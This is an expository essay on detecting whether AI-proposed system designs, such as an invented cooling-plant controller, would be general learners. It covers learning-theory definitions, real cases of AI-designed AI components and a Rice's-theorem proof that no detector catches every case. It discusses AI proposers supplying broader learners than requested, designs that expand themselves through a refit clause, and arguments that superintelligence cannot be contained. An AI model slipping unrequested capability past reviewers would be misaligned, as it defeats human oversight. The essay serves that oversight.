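# Detecting general learning capacity in AI-proposed system designs before they are built

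## What it means for a design to be a general learner

A general learner is a system whose performance improves with data or experience on a wide range of tasks, including tasks unlike the ones its makers had in mind. A narrow system, such as a spam filter or a thermostat, performs or learns only within a stated domain. The difference matters to anyone who has to approve a system before it is built, and AI systems now write some of the proposals. An AI asked for a narrow tool may still propose a general learner, because a program that can learn almost anything will often do the narrow job best by picking up features of the job that nobody thought to specify.

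A design is the full written specification of a system: its code, architecture, training procedure, data and computing budget. The proposing system is the AI that wrote the design. The reviewer is whoever decides whether the design may go ahead, together with any tools or other AI systems they use. The reviewer wants to know, before the system is built, whether it would be a general learner or would become one. This requires a precise definition of a general learner, and the literature offers several conflicting ones.

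### Three designs for a cooling plant

Suppose a property company asks an AI system to design a controller for the cooling plants in its office towers, which chill water and pump it around each building. Every few minutes, the controller decides how many chillers to run, how fast to turn the pumps and how cold to make the water. It should keep people comfortable while using as little electricity as possible. The AI system proposes three designs.

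Design A is a fixed table of rules, such as "if the outdoor air is above 28 degrees and the load is above 70 percent, start the second chiller".

Design B is a regression, a formula that estimates electricity use from a dozen sensor readings and the plant's settings. Every Monday the software refits the formula to the latest plant data, and the controller then picks the settings with the lowest estimate.

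Design C is a transformer meta-trained on 20,000 simulated plants. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of items and computes its output by repeatedly mixing information between them, in proportions that depend on the items themselves. Meta-training gives a network many tasks, rather than many examples of one task as in ordinary training, so that it learns how to learn a new one. Here each simulated plant is a task in which the network predicts what comes next in a log of that plant's readings, settings and electricity use. After 20,000 plants, the engineers freeze the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and install the controller in a real building. The controller then takes the building's own log as input, and its predictions improve as the log gets longer even though the weights stay fixed, a process called in-context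 learning.

The company would probably like design C best, since it could adapt to a clogged heat exchanger or a new pump without waiting for anyone. It is also the design the reviewer should examine most closely, but the reviewer can't tell why from the job description, which is the same for all three designs.

### What counts as learning, and how widely

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, define a learning algorithm by what goes in and what comes out. It is a map from a set of examples and a new query to a prediction:

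({(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, x′) → y′

A map of this shape qualifies only if its predictions improve as the set of examples grows. Designs B and C qualify, but Design A does not, because its table gives the same answer however much data the plant has produced.

Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026), in *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*, put "improve" into mathematics. For them a task consists of the possible inputs, the possible outputs, a probability distribution over the data, and a loss function that scores mistakes. The risk R of a predictor is its expected loss on data from that distribution. Write R₀ for the lowest risk that any predictor could reach on the task. The learning curve of an algorithm A is then

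α(n) = E[R(A(S)) − R₀],

where the average runs over example sets S of size n. They call A a valid learning algorithm for the task if the curve never rises as n grows and eventually drops below any positive number one cares to name.

This standard is demanding. Design B fits a straight-line formula, so its curve will level off above zero on any plant whose electricity use does not follow a straight line. By the strict definition, design B is then not a learner, though it plainly learns. The looser wording of Kirsch and colleagues is safer for a review, since a reviewer would still want to catch a system that improves a lot on a great many tasks and then stalls.

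Designs B and C also differ in where the learning procedure can be found. Woerner and colleagues call a system algorithm-explicit when someone has written the procedure down, as with the regression in design B. In an algorithm-implicit system, the procedure emerges in the weights during training and appears nowhere in the code. Design C is algorithm-implicit, and its specification contains a network and a training loop but no description of how the finished controller will learn. A system with frozen weights can also learn. Hu, Liu and colleagues prove in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* that a very small transformer whose weights never change can imitate a broad class of algorithms, including gradient descent and linear regression, if it receives the right input. Their proof constructs suitable weights but does not show that training would find them.

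Kirsch and colleagues sort systems into four types by how much and how widely they learn. These types apply to design C as follows.

| Type | Improves with examples? | Works beyond its training tasks? | How design C would behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task memorization | No | No | Good at once on the simulated plants, poor on a new building, and the log does not help |
| Task identification | Yes | No | Uses the log to work out which simulated plant it is dealing with |
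| Zero-shot generalization | No | Yes | Good at once on a new building, and the log adds nothing |
| General-purpose learning | Yes | Yes | Gets better on a new building as the log grows |

The same training code could produce all four. Kirsch and colleagues found in experiments that which one emerges depends largely on the number of training tasks and the size of the network.

Even the bottom row of the table may not describe a general learner for the purposes of a review. A controller that can learn to run any cooling plant but nothing else is still a narrow system. When Kirsch and colleagues describe the strong generalization they are after, they name datasets of handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs. The subjects differ, but every dataset consists of small images to sort into ten classes. A longer series for design C might start with another office tower, then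 move to a hospital that stores ice overnight, a district heating network, electricity prices and finally English sentences. The reviewer needs to know where in that series the controller stops improving.

### Why no learner is good at everything

There is a well-known argument that general learners cannot exist. It rests on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, have an example small enough to check by hand. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each day, from the earlier days alone, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. A prediction rule has to fix a guess for each of seven situations (no past days, two possible one-day pasts, four possible two-day pasts), so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules. Take any one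 of them. A correct or wrong guess on the first day settles what the first day was like, which settles the rule's next guess, and so on, so each pattern of hits and misses matches exactly one history. The rule is therefore perfect in one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one. Its average error is

(0 + 3 × ⅓ + 3 × ⅔ + 1) / 8 = ½.

This holds for a rule that expects tomorrow to resemble today and equally for one that expects the opposite. Neither beats a coin.

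The general theorem has the same structure. Every learner averages 50 percent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible problems with two answers. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes a second version, without averaging, in which every learner does badly on some task that another learner does perfectly.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that this rules out any definition of general AI whose scope is everything computable. They add that a finite energy budget spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, reach a similar conclusion from the study of language. Data never determine the answers for unseen cases, so a learner has to guess, and to guess it must favor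 some answers over others. Otherwise it could at best repeat its training set.

All of that is right, and it gives a reviewer much less comfort than it seems to. The coin-toss result depends on giving every history equal weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming from the start that the past carries no information about the future. They keep a more modest conclusion, that no learner working from data alone succeeds everywhere. Goldblum and colleagues go after the same assumption with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of bits. At most 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits or more, which for k = 20 is about one in half a million. Nearly everything in the theorem's average is therefore patternless noise that nobody could learn. Real datasets compress well, and they seem to share much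 of their structure across fields. To show this, the team rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into the shape of images and fed them to convolutional networks, an architecture for computer vision. The networks learned them, and the team could prove bounds on how far their errors on new data would exceed those in training. (So the words "vision model" in a design are weak evidence that the model can only learn vision.)

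Both camps could accept the claim in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that how well a learner generalizes depends on how closely its assumptions match the real world. That leaves open how many real tasks one set of assumptions can serve. The No Free Lunch theorems do not answer this question, though people have long cited them as if they did. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) describes people using them to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that research should stick to specific domains.

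The same confusion arose in a public dispute in 2025 between Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper with Goldfeder and colleagues, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and granted that the no free lunch theorem constrains any finite system. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans, with finite memory and time, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is probably true, but the fraction includes medicine, law, chemistry and breaking into computers, and a machine that could learn to handle the same range of problems would be a general learner for any purpose a reviewer cares about. "General" therefore has to mean general over a stated range of tasks.

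Stating it also explains why design B is narrow, even though least squares, the usual way to fit a regression, works as readily on wine prices or exam marks as on chiller data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms need two inputs, the data and a model, where the model is the set of formulas the algorithm may choose from. Design B's model allows only straight-line formulas over a dozen named sensors, which limits what least squares can learn. The reviewer should therefore judge the whole design with its model in place, and look closely at any clause that lets the model change.

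### One word, several meanings

Published work gives limited help in stating the range. Woerner and colleagues complain that papers use "universal" and "general-purpose" inconsistently and often define neither. One system they cite is described as universal although it accepts only inputs of a fixed size. Kirsch and colleagues put "general-purpose" in the name of another, the transformer GPICL, but tested it on a single kind of data. *Meta-Learning and Universality* (2017) uses "universality" to mean that a network can approximate any map from a training set and a test input to an output. This definition covers what a network could express with suitable weights, but leaves open what it will learn after a particular course of training. Goldfeder and colleagues find definitions of artificial general intelligence similarly inconsistent. Some require that a system can do tasks out of the box,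 others that it can learn to do them, and the required tasks range from anything at all to only the important things that humans do.

Woerner and colleagues offer their own two-step definition. An algorithm is universally valid with respect to a distribution of tasks if it is a valid learning algorithm, in the sense of the falling curve above, for every task in that distribution. It is practically universal if it is universally valid on a distribution that includes test tasks with kinds of inputs or outputs that were absent from training. This definition is useful because anyone who claims universal validity has to specify the distribution of tasks it covers.

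They then tested their own system, TAIL, on this kind of jump. TAIL is a transformer meta-trained only on images, and they had it sort film reviews into positive and negative and music clips by genre. With five examples per class, it got 89.6 percent of the reviews and 55.3 percent of the clips right. A slightly modified version of GPICL with the same image training scored 50.9 and 20.0 percent, about what guessing would score. So GPICL was narrow on this test, even though its name includes "general-purpose".

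TAIL's result is also somewhat less impressive than it appears, because all the systems received their data through pretrained encoders, separate networks that turn text or sound into lists of numbers and do much of the processing in advance. A simple method with no meta-training, which compares each item with the examples of each class, scored 88.9 and 54.7 percent through the same encoders. TAIL's image training carried over to text and sound, but it added less than a percentage point to what the encoders already made possible. Woerner and colleagues also note that TAIL handles only classification so far.

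Taken literally, practical universality is also easy to satisfy. If design C trained on plants with twelve sensors and could then learn a plant with fifteen, it would have handled a kind of input absent from its training, but this would be evidence only of a good cooling controller. A reviewer who uses the definition therefore has to specify the distribution by naming held-out domains, which are fields of tasks kept out of training and used only to test whether learning carries over. For design C, these might be traffic flow, protein measurements and text. An improving learning curve on all three would be strong evidence of a general learner.

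### Capacity to learn and knowledge already held

What a finished system would know is not enough to judge its design. Design C trains only on simulated cooling plants, so it would contain no language, geography or facts about people, but this does not show that it would be harmless.

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains why this does not follow. MDL stands for minimum description length. Drexler imagines an AI system that can already improve other AI systems, and proposes having it rewrite a capable learner as the smallest program that still passes a broad set of tests after suitable lessons. Vocabulary and most other facts take up a lot of space and are easy to teach again, so the rewrite leaves them out. The result is a compact program that can learn almost anything despite containing almost no knowledge. His everyday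 example is the infant, whom people consider intelligent for its ability to learn, even though it lacks adult competence. The scheme is a proposal without experimental support, and it presupposes an AI more capable than any that existed in 2015. The distinction between learning ability and learned content does not depend on such an AI, since Drexler points out that ordinary deep learning already separates the two, with short specifications for the learner and gigabytes of data for the content.

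A small program, or one with very dull training data, may therefore still be a general learner. Conversely, Drexler suggests putting a trained specialist through a second round of compression that removes its ability to learn but keeps its skill. He also suggests starting every task from the same saved state, so that nothing accumulates from one task to the next. The property company could do something similar with design C by wiping its log every midnight. This would limit the controller to one day's worth of learning, but it wouldn't narrow the range of things the controller can learn. Drexler also warns that specialists can be combined. A cooling controller, a lift scheduler and a door-access system that pass messages to one another might together have abilities that reviewing each one separately would not reveal.

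### Three questions and two errors

"Is this design a general learner?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

Whether a design is a general learner as written depends on the code that would run in the building, before any training. Design A is not a general learner in this sense, and neither is design B, with its dozen sensors. Design C is harder to classify because a transformer with random weights learns nothing from a log, but the training loop around it uses gradient descent, which Kirsch and colleagues class as a general-purpose learning algorithm. Design C is a general learner if the company installs the loop along with the controller, free to retrain on whatever data arrive, but not if the loop stays with the engineers. The reviewer can look for such features in the text of a design, although Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out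 any program that would classify every design correctly.

The main question for design C is whether training would make it a general learner. This depends on how varied the 20,000 simulated plants are, how large the network is, and how long training runs. The network's code has little bearing on it. If two designs had identical code but different simulators, training could make one a general learner and not the other.

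A design that is not a general learner when it is built may become one by changing itself. Suppose design B's Monday refit may also add new data sources and replace the straight-line formula with any model in a public software library that fits the data better. In the first week, the system is a regression on a dozen sensors. A year later, it could be a large neural network that reads the building's calendar and door-access records. One line in an otherwise ordinary design can permit this, and a reviewer who asked only about the first day's code would have approved the design.

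The reviewer can err by passing a general learner or by rejecting a narrow system. If a general learner passes, the company will build, at full size, a system whose abilities go beyond anything the review considered. It would give the controller only the safeguards suited to a thermostat, connect it to live data, and install it in every tower it owns. Woerner and colleagues, who want broader learners and are building one, acknowledge a milder version of this danger, that people may apply a broadly adaptable model in inappropriate contexts or trust it beyond what its tests support. If a narrow system is rejected, the company falls back on design A and uses more electricity for years. If that happens often, engineers will look for ways around the review.

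A stricter test misses fewer general learners but rejects more narrow systems, and if general learners are rare, it rejects many narrow systems for each general learner it catches. Suppose, for illustration, that one design in a hundred is a general learner, and that a test flags nine in ten general learners and one in ten narrow systems. Out of 1,000 designs, it flags 9 general learners and 99 narrow systems, so eleven of every twelve flagged designs are narrow, and it still misses one general learner. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to miss one general learner than to reject 99 narrow systems. Experience will not easily settle this, because both errors tend to stay hidden. If a general learner passes the test and is used to cool a building, it will cool the building well, and people are unlikely to check anything else. Nobody finds out that a rejected system was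 narrow, because it never runs.

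## What AI systems have designed so far

Design C, the cooling controller that might be able to learn far more than cooling, is an invented example. But AI systems have been designing parts of other AI systems for several years, so there are real cases to compare it with. For each AI designer, the relevant facts are what its makers requested, how much it was free to change, what it produced, and whether anyone tested the result outside its intended field.

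Some teams ask an AI system to design a learning algorithm, which is a procedure for training other systems. Self-modifying agents such as Hyperagents are closely related to these projects. Other teams ask for a solution to one task, such as a network that sorts tissue images. A general design is a success when the team asked for a learning algorithm, but a general learner is worrying when the team asked for a task solution.

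### A learning rule discovered on Atari games

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and collects rewards. An update rule turns that experience into changes to the agent's weights. Researchers have traditionally written these rules by hand. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) considers finding them automatically from data, and calls it an open question whether this could produce alternatives to basic concepts such as the value function, an estimate of future reward. It lists algorithms "better adapted to specific environments" as one hoped-for benefit, so even a request for a learning algorithm can be a request for something fairly narrow.

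Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a system called DiscoRL in *Nature* (2025). Each DiscoRL agent outputs a policy π, which gives the probability of each action, and two lists of numbers, y and z. The researchers assigned no meaning to y and z, so their use could be determined by the search.

A second network, the meta-network, takes the place of the handwritten rule. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a reader's summary of the *Nature* article, sets out how it works. The meta-network takes in a short stretch of play, consisting of the agent's outputs, the rewards and a signal for when a game ends. It then produces targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ, and the agent adjusts its weights θ to reduce the loss

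L(θ) = E[D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux].

Here D measures how far an output is from its target, and L_aux covers a few extra outputs whose meaning the researchers did fix, such as the value of an action. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets are noise and the agents learn nothing useful from them.

To improve the rule, DiscoRL runs a population of agents, each in its own environment and all sharing the same meta-network. After the agents have made a number of updates, the system estimates their performance J and works out how to change the meta-network's weights η:

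∇_η J ≈ E[(∇_η θ)(∇_θ J)].

The first factor measures how an agent's weights would have differed under a slightly different rule. The second measures how the agent's performance would change if its weights changed. Their product, the meta-gradient, shows which change to the rule would have made the agents better learners. Repeating this step many times turns the random network into a working learning algorithm, which the researchers then freeze and use to train new agents.

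Disco57, the rule discovered on 57 Atari games, achieved an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) of 13.86 on those games, higher than the published human-designed rules. The team then used Disco57 to train new agents in environments that had not been used to discover it. It beat the published methods it was compared with on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. On NetHack, an old and very difficult dungeon game, it would have placed third in a 2021 competition without using any rewards or subtasks tailored to the game.

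The search optimized scores on Atari games, not NetHack, yet it produced a rule that also worked outside Atari. This is probably partly because the meta-network never receives the screen image. Its inputs are quantities that any agent of this kind produces, so the rule has little specific to Atari to depend on. But the researchers chose those inputs, and they wanted a general algorithm, using Atari only to train the rule. DiscoRL therefore shows that scores from a narrow field can be enough to find a broad learning algorithm, but it does not show that a request for an Atari player would produce one.

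The general part of Disco57 is the learning rule itself, since an agent it trains on NetHack has learned to play only NetHack. A reviewer would therefore also want to know whether the rule stays in the laboratory or is installed in the building with the controller. Reading the code would reveal little about what the rule does, because the rule consists of network weights (Woerner and colleagues call such rules algorithm-implicit). When the DeepMind team examined the discovered predictions, they found signals that rise before large rewards and others that predict how random the agent's future choices will be, but they do not have a full account of how the rule works.

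The team searched for a second rule, Disco103, using 103 environments, adding ProcGen and the three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30 to Atari. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to the best published result on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Oh and colleagues credit the number, diversity and complexity of the environments, along with the total amount of experience. This fits the finding of Kirsch and colleagues that broad learning depends on the number of training tasks. However, according to the *Paper Notes*, the Disco103 search used 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours, while the Disco57 search used 1,024 cores for 64 hours. Disco103 therefore had nearly twice the computing as well as more varied environments, and these two runs alone can't separate the effects of the two.

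According to the notes, most of the evidence comes from games with a fixed set of moves. It is still unknown whether the result holds for continuous control, where an action can be any value in a range, such as a pump speed.

### Language-model layers and a drug predictor

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system of language models that write code. It looks more like the proposing system a reviewer would face. Its task was to improve the attention layer, one component of a language model. Ordinary attention compares every item in a text with every other item, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. Linear attention carries forward a compact memory of what came before, so doubling the length only doubles the work. ASI-Arch had to beat DeltaNet, a linear-attention design made by people.

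It had no menu of permitted parts. One agent proposed a layer and wrote the code, drawing on past results and about 150 notes distilled from 100 research papers. Other agents debugged the code, ran the training and analyzed the outcome for the next round. The researchers fixed the training data and the training procedure. They also required that the layer cost less than ordinary attention and that it never let later words influence the processing of earlier ones. Each design received the score

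Fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + judge],

where the first two terms are improvements over DeltaNet, passed through a function σ that keeps either from dominating. The third is a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and efficiency.

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models of 20 million parameters. The team retrained about 150 of the successful designs at 340 million parameters, and 105 of them beat the existing designs at that size. The team then trained five designs at 1.3 billion parameters. The best of these averaged 52.01 percent on 14 accuracy benchmarks, compared with 51.04 percent for DeltaNet. The gain is less than one percentage point, but it is nearly three times the gain over DeltaNet made by Mamba2, the strongest human-made design in the comparison.

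On the six benchmarks not used in the search, the five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.29 points, though one scored slightly below it. The average gain on the benchmarks used in the search was 0.77 points. Xu and colleagues also had ASI-Arch derive design rules from its 105 successes and apply them to three other families of language-model layers, which gained between 0.14 and 2.05 points. These are fair tests of whether the designs overfit, but they all stay within language modeling, so they don't show whether the new layers would learn protein measurements or traffic flow better than the old ones. The team had also asked for a layer that can model text of any kind, so a broad result would essentially have been requested.

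A follow-up from the same laboratory gives the most useful comparison in the record. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, put a similar loop of language-model agents to work on several assignments. Their architecture results should not count as a second success, because they consist of the same 1,773 rounds and 105 architectures, with identical benchmark scores for the five finalists. (The two papers disagree about how long those finalists trained. One gives 15 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and the other 100 billion, so one of the figures is presumably a mistake.)

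A new assignment was to redesign GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for language models that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. The search scored candidate algorithms on six mathematics benchmarks and, in 300 rounds, found ten that beat GRPO. The team then moved to a larger model and added tests in coding, finance, science and abstract reasoning. Three of the algorithms improved on GRPO in every field. On AMC32, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best algorithm raised accuracy from 67.5 to 80 percent. Here too, learning algorithms selected in one field helped in others, though the language model they trained already had some competence in all of them.

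In another, much narrower new assignment, ASI-Evolve had to improve DrugBAN, a network that predicts whether a drug molecule will interact with a given protein. It could restructure how the network combines drug and protein information, drawing on notes from about 80 papers, and it tried more than 100 architectures. The best one uses Sinkhorn attention, which balances the attention between parts of the drug and parts of the protein. It also pools information by molecular substructure and protein domain, and keeps only the strongest interactions.

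Xu and colleagues tested the model on drugs that were absent from training. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a real interaction above a false one, rose from 79.15 to 86.09 percent. It rose from 82.26 to 85.82 percent for unseen proteins, and from 76.47 to 80.83 percent when both the drug and the protein were new. They call this generalization. Kirsch and colleagues would class it as zero-shot generalization, because the finished model makes good predictions about new molecules without learning anything further. Xu and colleagues did not test the model outside drug-target prediction.

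Using much the same procedure, ASI-Evolve produced layers for general language models when asked for those and what looks like a specialist when asked for a drug predictor. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that how general a design is depends on how broad the assignment is. But this is a single comparison, and nearly everything else changed too, including the starting network, the supply of research papers and the scoring. DrugBAN was a specialist before ASI-Evolve modified it, and a designer that edits a specialist will tend to return one. Sinkhorn attention is also a fairly general way to match two sets of things, so perhaps the improved network could learn other matching problems if retrained, but nobody tested this.

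### Starting without a specialist

An AI designer has more room to produce something unexpected when it isn't given a design to start from. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) provides no starting architecture and no list of allowed components. Each task fixes the inputs, outputs, data and scoring, and language models design everything between input and output, as well as the loss function. One model proposes an idea and another writes the code. The prompts hide dataset names so that the models rely less on what they remember about famous benchmarks.

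EvoTreeNAD keeps every design in a family tree. A design's value is the average of the best 10 to 20 percent of scores among the design and all its descendants. In a family of 20, with the setting at 10 percent, only the best two scores count, and the other 18 don't affect the value, however low they are. To choose which design to extend, the search starts at the top of the tree and follows the branch with the highest value down until it reaches a design with room for another child. Because it starts from the top each time, it can return to a branch it had previously passed over.

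The system designed image classifiers. The best had error rates of 2.05 percent on CIFAR-10 and 15.09 percent on CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, and the system beat the strongest listed competitor on all six of its medical-imaging tasks. Each task had its own search and its own architecture, trained from scratch. The system therefore worked across eight tasks, but the main experiments do not test any single design on a second task, so they leave open how widely the designs themselves could learn.

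*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes AgentNAS, a system in which a language model defines its own search space. The model first designs a complete network for the task, then marks up to 20 slots in it and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each. A conventional search algorithm then looks for the best combination. There can be as many as 8²⁰ combinations, about a billion billion, but they use at most 160 modules, which a reviewer could read before the search began.

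AgentNAS achieved the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from medical signals to simulated fluid flow. For seven of them, the language model was given the shape of the inputs and outputs and the scoring method, but a placeholder replaced the task's name. The model could examine the data, and Jeong and colleagues report that it recognized the true subject only once, when the data were chess positions. AgentNAS still beat the earlier methods at matching texts to their authors, with an error rate of 44.17 percent against 45.98.

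Blind assignments, in which the designer doesn't know what its data are about, deserve more attention than they have had. Such a designer can't build in much knowledge of the subject, so its design has to rely more on learning. If any existing designs have generality that nobody requested, blind assignments seem a likely place to find them. But the main results report each network's score on the task it was made for, as they do for EvoTreeNAD.

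### The missing case

None of these cases involved someone asking for a narrow tool and receiving a system that tests showed to be a general learner. A reviewer should look at where the researchers tested before taking comfort from this.

| Assignment | Field used for scoring during the search | Later tests outside that field |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoRL: learning rule (Disco57) | Atari games | ProcGen, Crafter, NetHack and others |
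| ASI-Evolve: learning algorithm for language models | Mathematics | Coding, finance, science, abstract reasoning |
| ASI-Arch: language-model layers | Text | None beyond text |
| ASI-Evolve: drug-target predictor | Drug-protein pairs | None, only new drugs and proteins |
| EvoTreeNAD: image classifiers | One image task per search | None in the main experiments |
| AgentNAS: task-specific networks | One task per search | None in the main results |

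Teams that wanted a learning algorithm tested it in other fields. The main results for systems designed to solve a specific task include no such test, so the fact that none showed general learning ability is very weak evidence that they lack it. A drug predictor that could also learn other tasks would have produced the same published numbers.

Published successes probably exaggerate how often a learning algorithm found in one field works in others. Transfer to new environments is a large part of what made DiscoRL worth publishing, and a rule that worked only on Atari would have made a much weaker paper. For task solutions, the published record understates how often a design can learn other tasks. A team that wants a better image classifier has no reason to test whether it can also learn music, and journal reviewers are unlikely to ask for that test.

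Most designs are also dropped before anyone examines them closely. Of the 1,773 designs in the ASI-Arch search, only five were tested on benchmarks that the search had not used. The system also discards any design whose training loss is more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, because the model probably has access to the answers. This precaution is sensible, but it would also discard a design that had a much greater ability to learn.

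Another reason to expect few surprises in this record is that the experiments left little room for them. EvoTreeNAD could design any network, but people had already decided that the network would train on one set of labeled images and then stop. In the cooling example, the proposing system chose both the architecture and the training tasks for a whole system, which none of these designers could do, and training on 20,000 varied tasks could turn a cooling controller into a more general system. ASI-Evolve worked on architectures, training data and learning algorithms, but in separate assignments.

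Reviewers therefore cannot reliably estimate from this record how often a narrow request produces a general learner. They do have reason to be more suspicious of a design that contains a learning algorithm, since algorithms selected in one field have repeatedly worked in others. Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Researchers could retrain DrugBAN and its evolved successor on matching problems from an unrelated field and compare their learning curves. If the successor also learned those problems better, ASI-Evolve would have produced some generality that nobody requested.

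## Why no program can spot every general learner from its code

Because past designs offer so little guidance, the reviewer has to judge each new one on its own. The most convenient tool would be a detector, a program that reads the text of a design and reports whether it is a general learner. It could screen thousands of proposals before anyone paid for training. But no detector can be right about every design. The proof is short enough to give in full, though several authors have read too much into it.

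### Rice's theorem

Two programs can sort the same list of names in different ways. One swaps neighboring names until everything is in order, while the other splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. The second is much faster on long lists, but both return the same answer for every list, so they compute the same function. A semantic property depends only on the function a program computes, so programs that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. Returning the names in alphabetical order is a semantic property, while having fewer than 500 lines is a structural one, since anyone can check it by looking at the text.

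Write φ_M for the function that a program M computes. It may be undefined for some inputs, because M may run forever on them. A set P of programs is semantic if

M ∈ P and φ_N = φ_M together imply N ∈ P,

and it is nontrivial if at least one program belongs to P and at least one does not. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a result that amounts to this:

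If P is semantic and nontrivial, no program can take the text of an arbitrary program M and always stop with the correct answer to whether M ∈ P.

Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. The theorem holds only if the property is both nontrivial and semantic. If every program had the property, it would be trivial, and a detector could always answer "yes". Having fewer than 500 lines is nontrivial but not semantic, and a detector can check it by counting lines.

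The theorem applies to general learners if being one is a nontrivial semantic property. Kirsch and colleagues define a learning algorithm purely by its inputs and outputs. We can call such an algorithm general if its predictions improve with more examples on every task in some stated range. Whether a program qualifies then depends only on the function it computes, so the property is semantic. It is also nontrivial, because some programs qualify and design A, the fixed table of rules for the cooling plant, does not.

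### The proof for general learners

The proof relies on an older result about the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program M will eventually stop when it runs on a given input w. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program H can do this correctly for every M and w. If H existed, someone could write a program G that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input, and does the opposite. If H outputs "yes", G loops forever, and if H outputs "no", G stops. When G runs on its own text, H's output for that run is therefore wrong, so H cannot exist.

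Suppose next that someone has a perfect detector for general learners, and let L be a program that everyone accepts as a general learner. For any M and w, an engineer can write the following design, D:

1. Take in the examples and the query, and set them aside.
2. Run M on w and ignore its output.
3. If M stops, run L on the examples and the query, and return L's prediction.

If M stops on w, D gives the same predictions as L after a delay, so D is a general learner. If M never stops, D never reaches step 3, so it makes no predictions and learns nothing. D is therefore a general learner exactly when M stops on w. A perfect detector could determine from D's code, without running it, whether M stops on w. This works for every M and w, so the detector would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no perfect detector exists.

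*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves Rice's theorem in general by the same construction, replacing L with any program that has the property. If a program that never answers counts as having the property, step 3 instead uses a program that lacks it, and the detector's "yes" and "no" are swapped.

An engineer might reject D because it may hang before its first answer. Design D′ avoids this by limiting how long it runs M. When the building's log has n entries, D′ runs M on w for only n steps. If M has stopped by then, D′ uses L, and otherwise it takes its settings from design A's table. D′ always answers, and it cools the building in either case. It becomes a general learner once the log is long enough if M eventually stops, and remains a table of rules forever if M never does. Even a detector that worked only on designs like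 D′ would solve the halting problem, so requiring a guarantee that every design halts does not by itself remove the difficulty.

M can be an ordinary program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses one that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. If M runs the same search, design D′ needs only a few extra lines, all of them readable, yet whether it will ever become a general learner is a famous open problem in mathematics. A sensible reviewer would not try to solve it, but would ask why a cooling controller needs this search and send the design back.

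### Arbitrary programs and particular designs

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used this kind of argument to reach a much larger conclusion. They define a superintelligence as a machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They also define a program, HaltHarm, which runs a program T on an input I and then, if T stops, harms humans. If a program could decide whether any given program harms humans, it could be applied to HaltHarm to find out whether T stops. No program can do that for every T and I, so the question of harm is undecidable. To extend this result to a superintelligence, they assume that it must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no program could contain it, in the sense of blocking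 its actions exactly when they would do harm.

They also make a claim that is more relevant to reviewing designs. They argue that "display superintelligence" is a nontrivial property, so Rice's theorem makes it undecidable, and "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived." They consider formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification. They set it aside because its methods cover only restricted kinds of programs, which they think are too limited for machines meant to help with epidemics or climate change.

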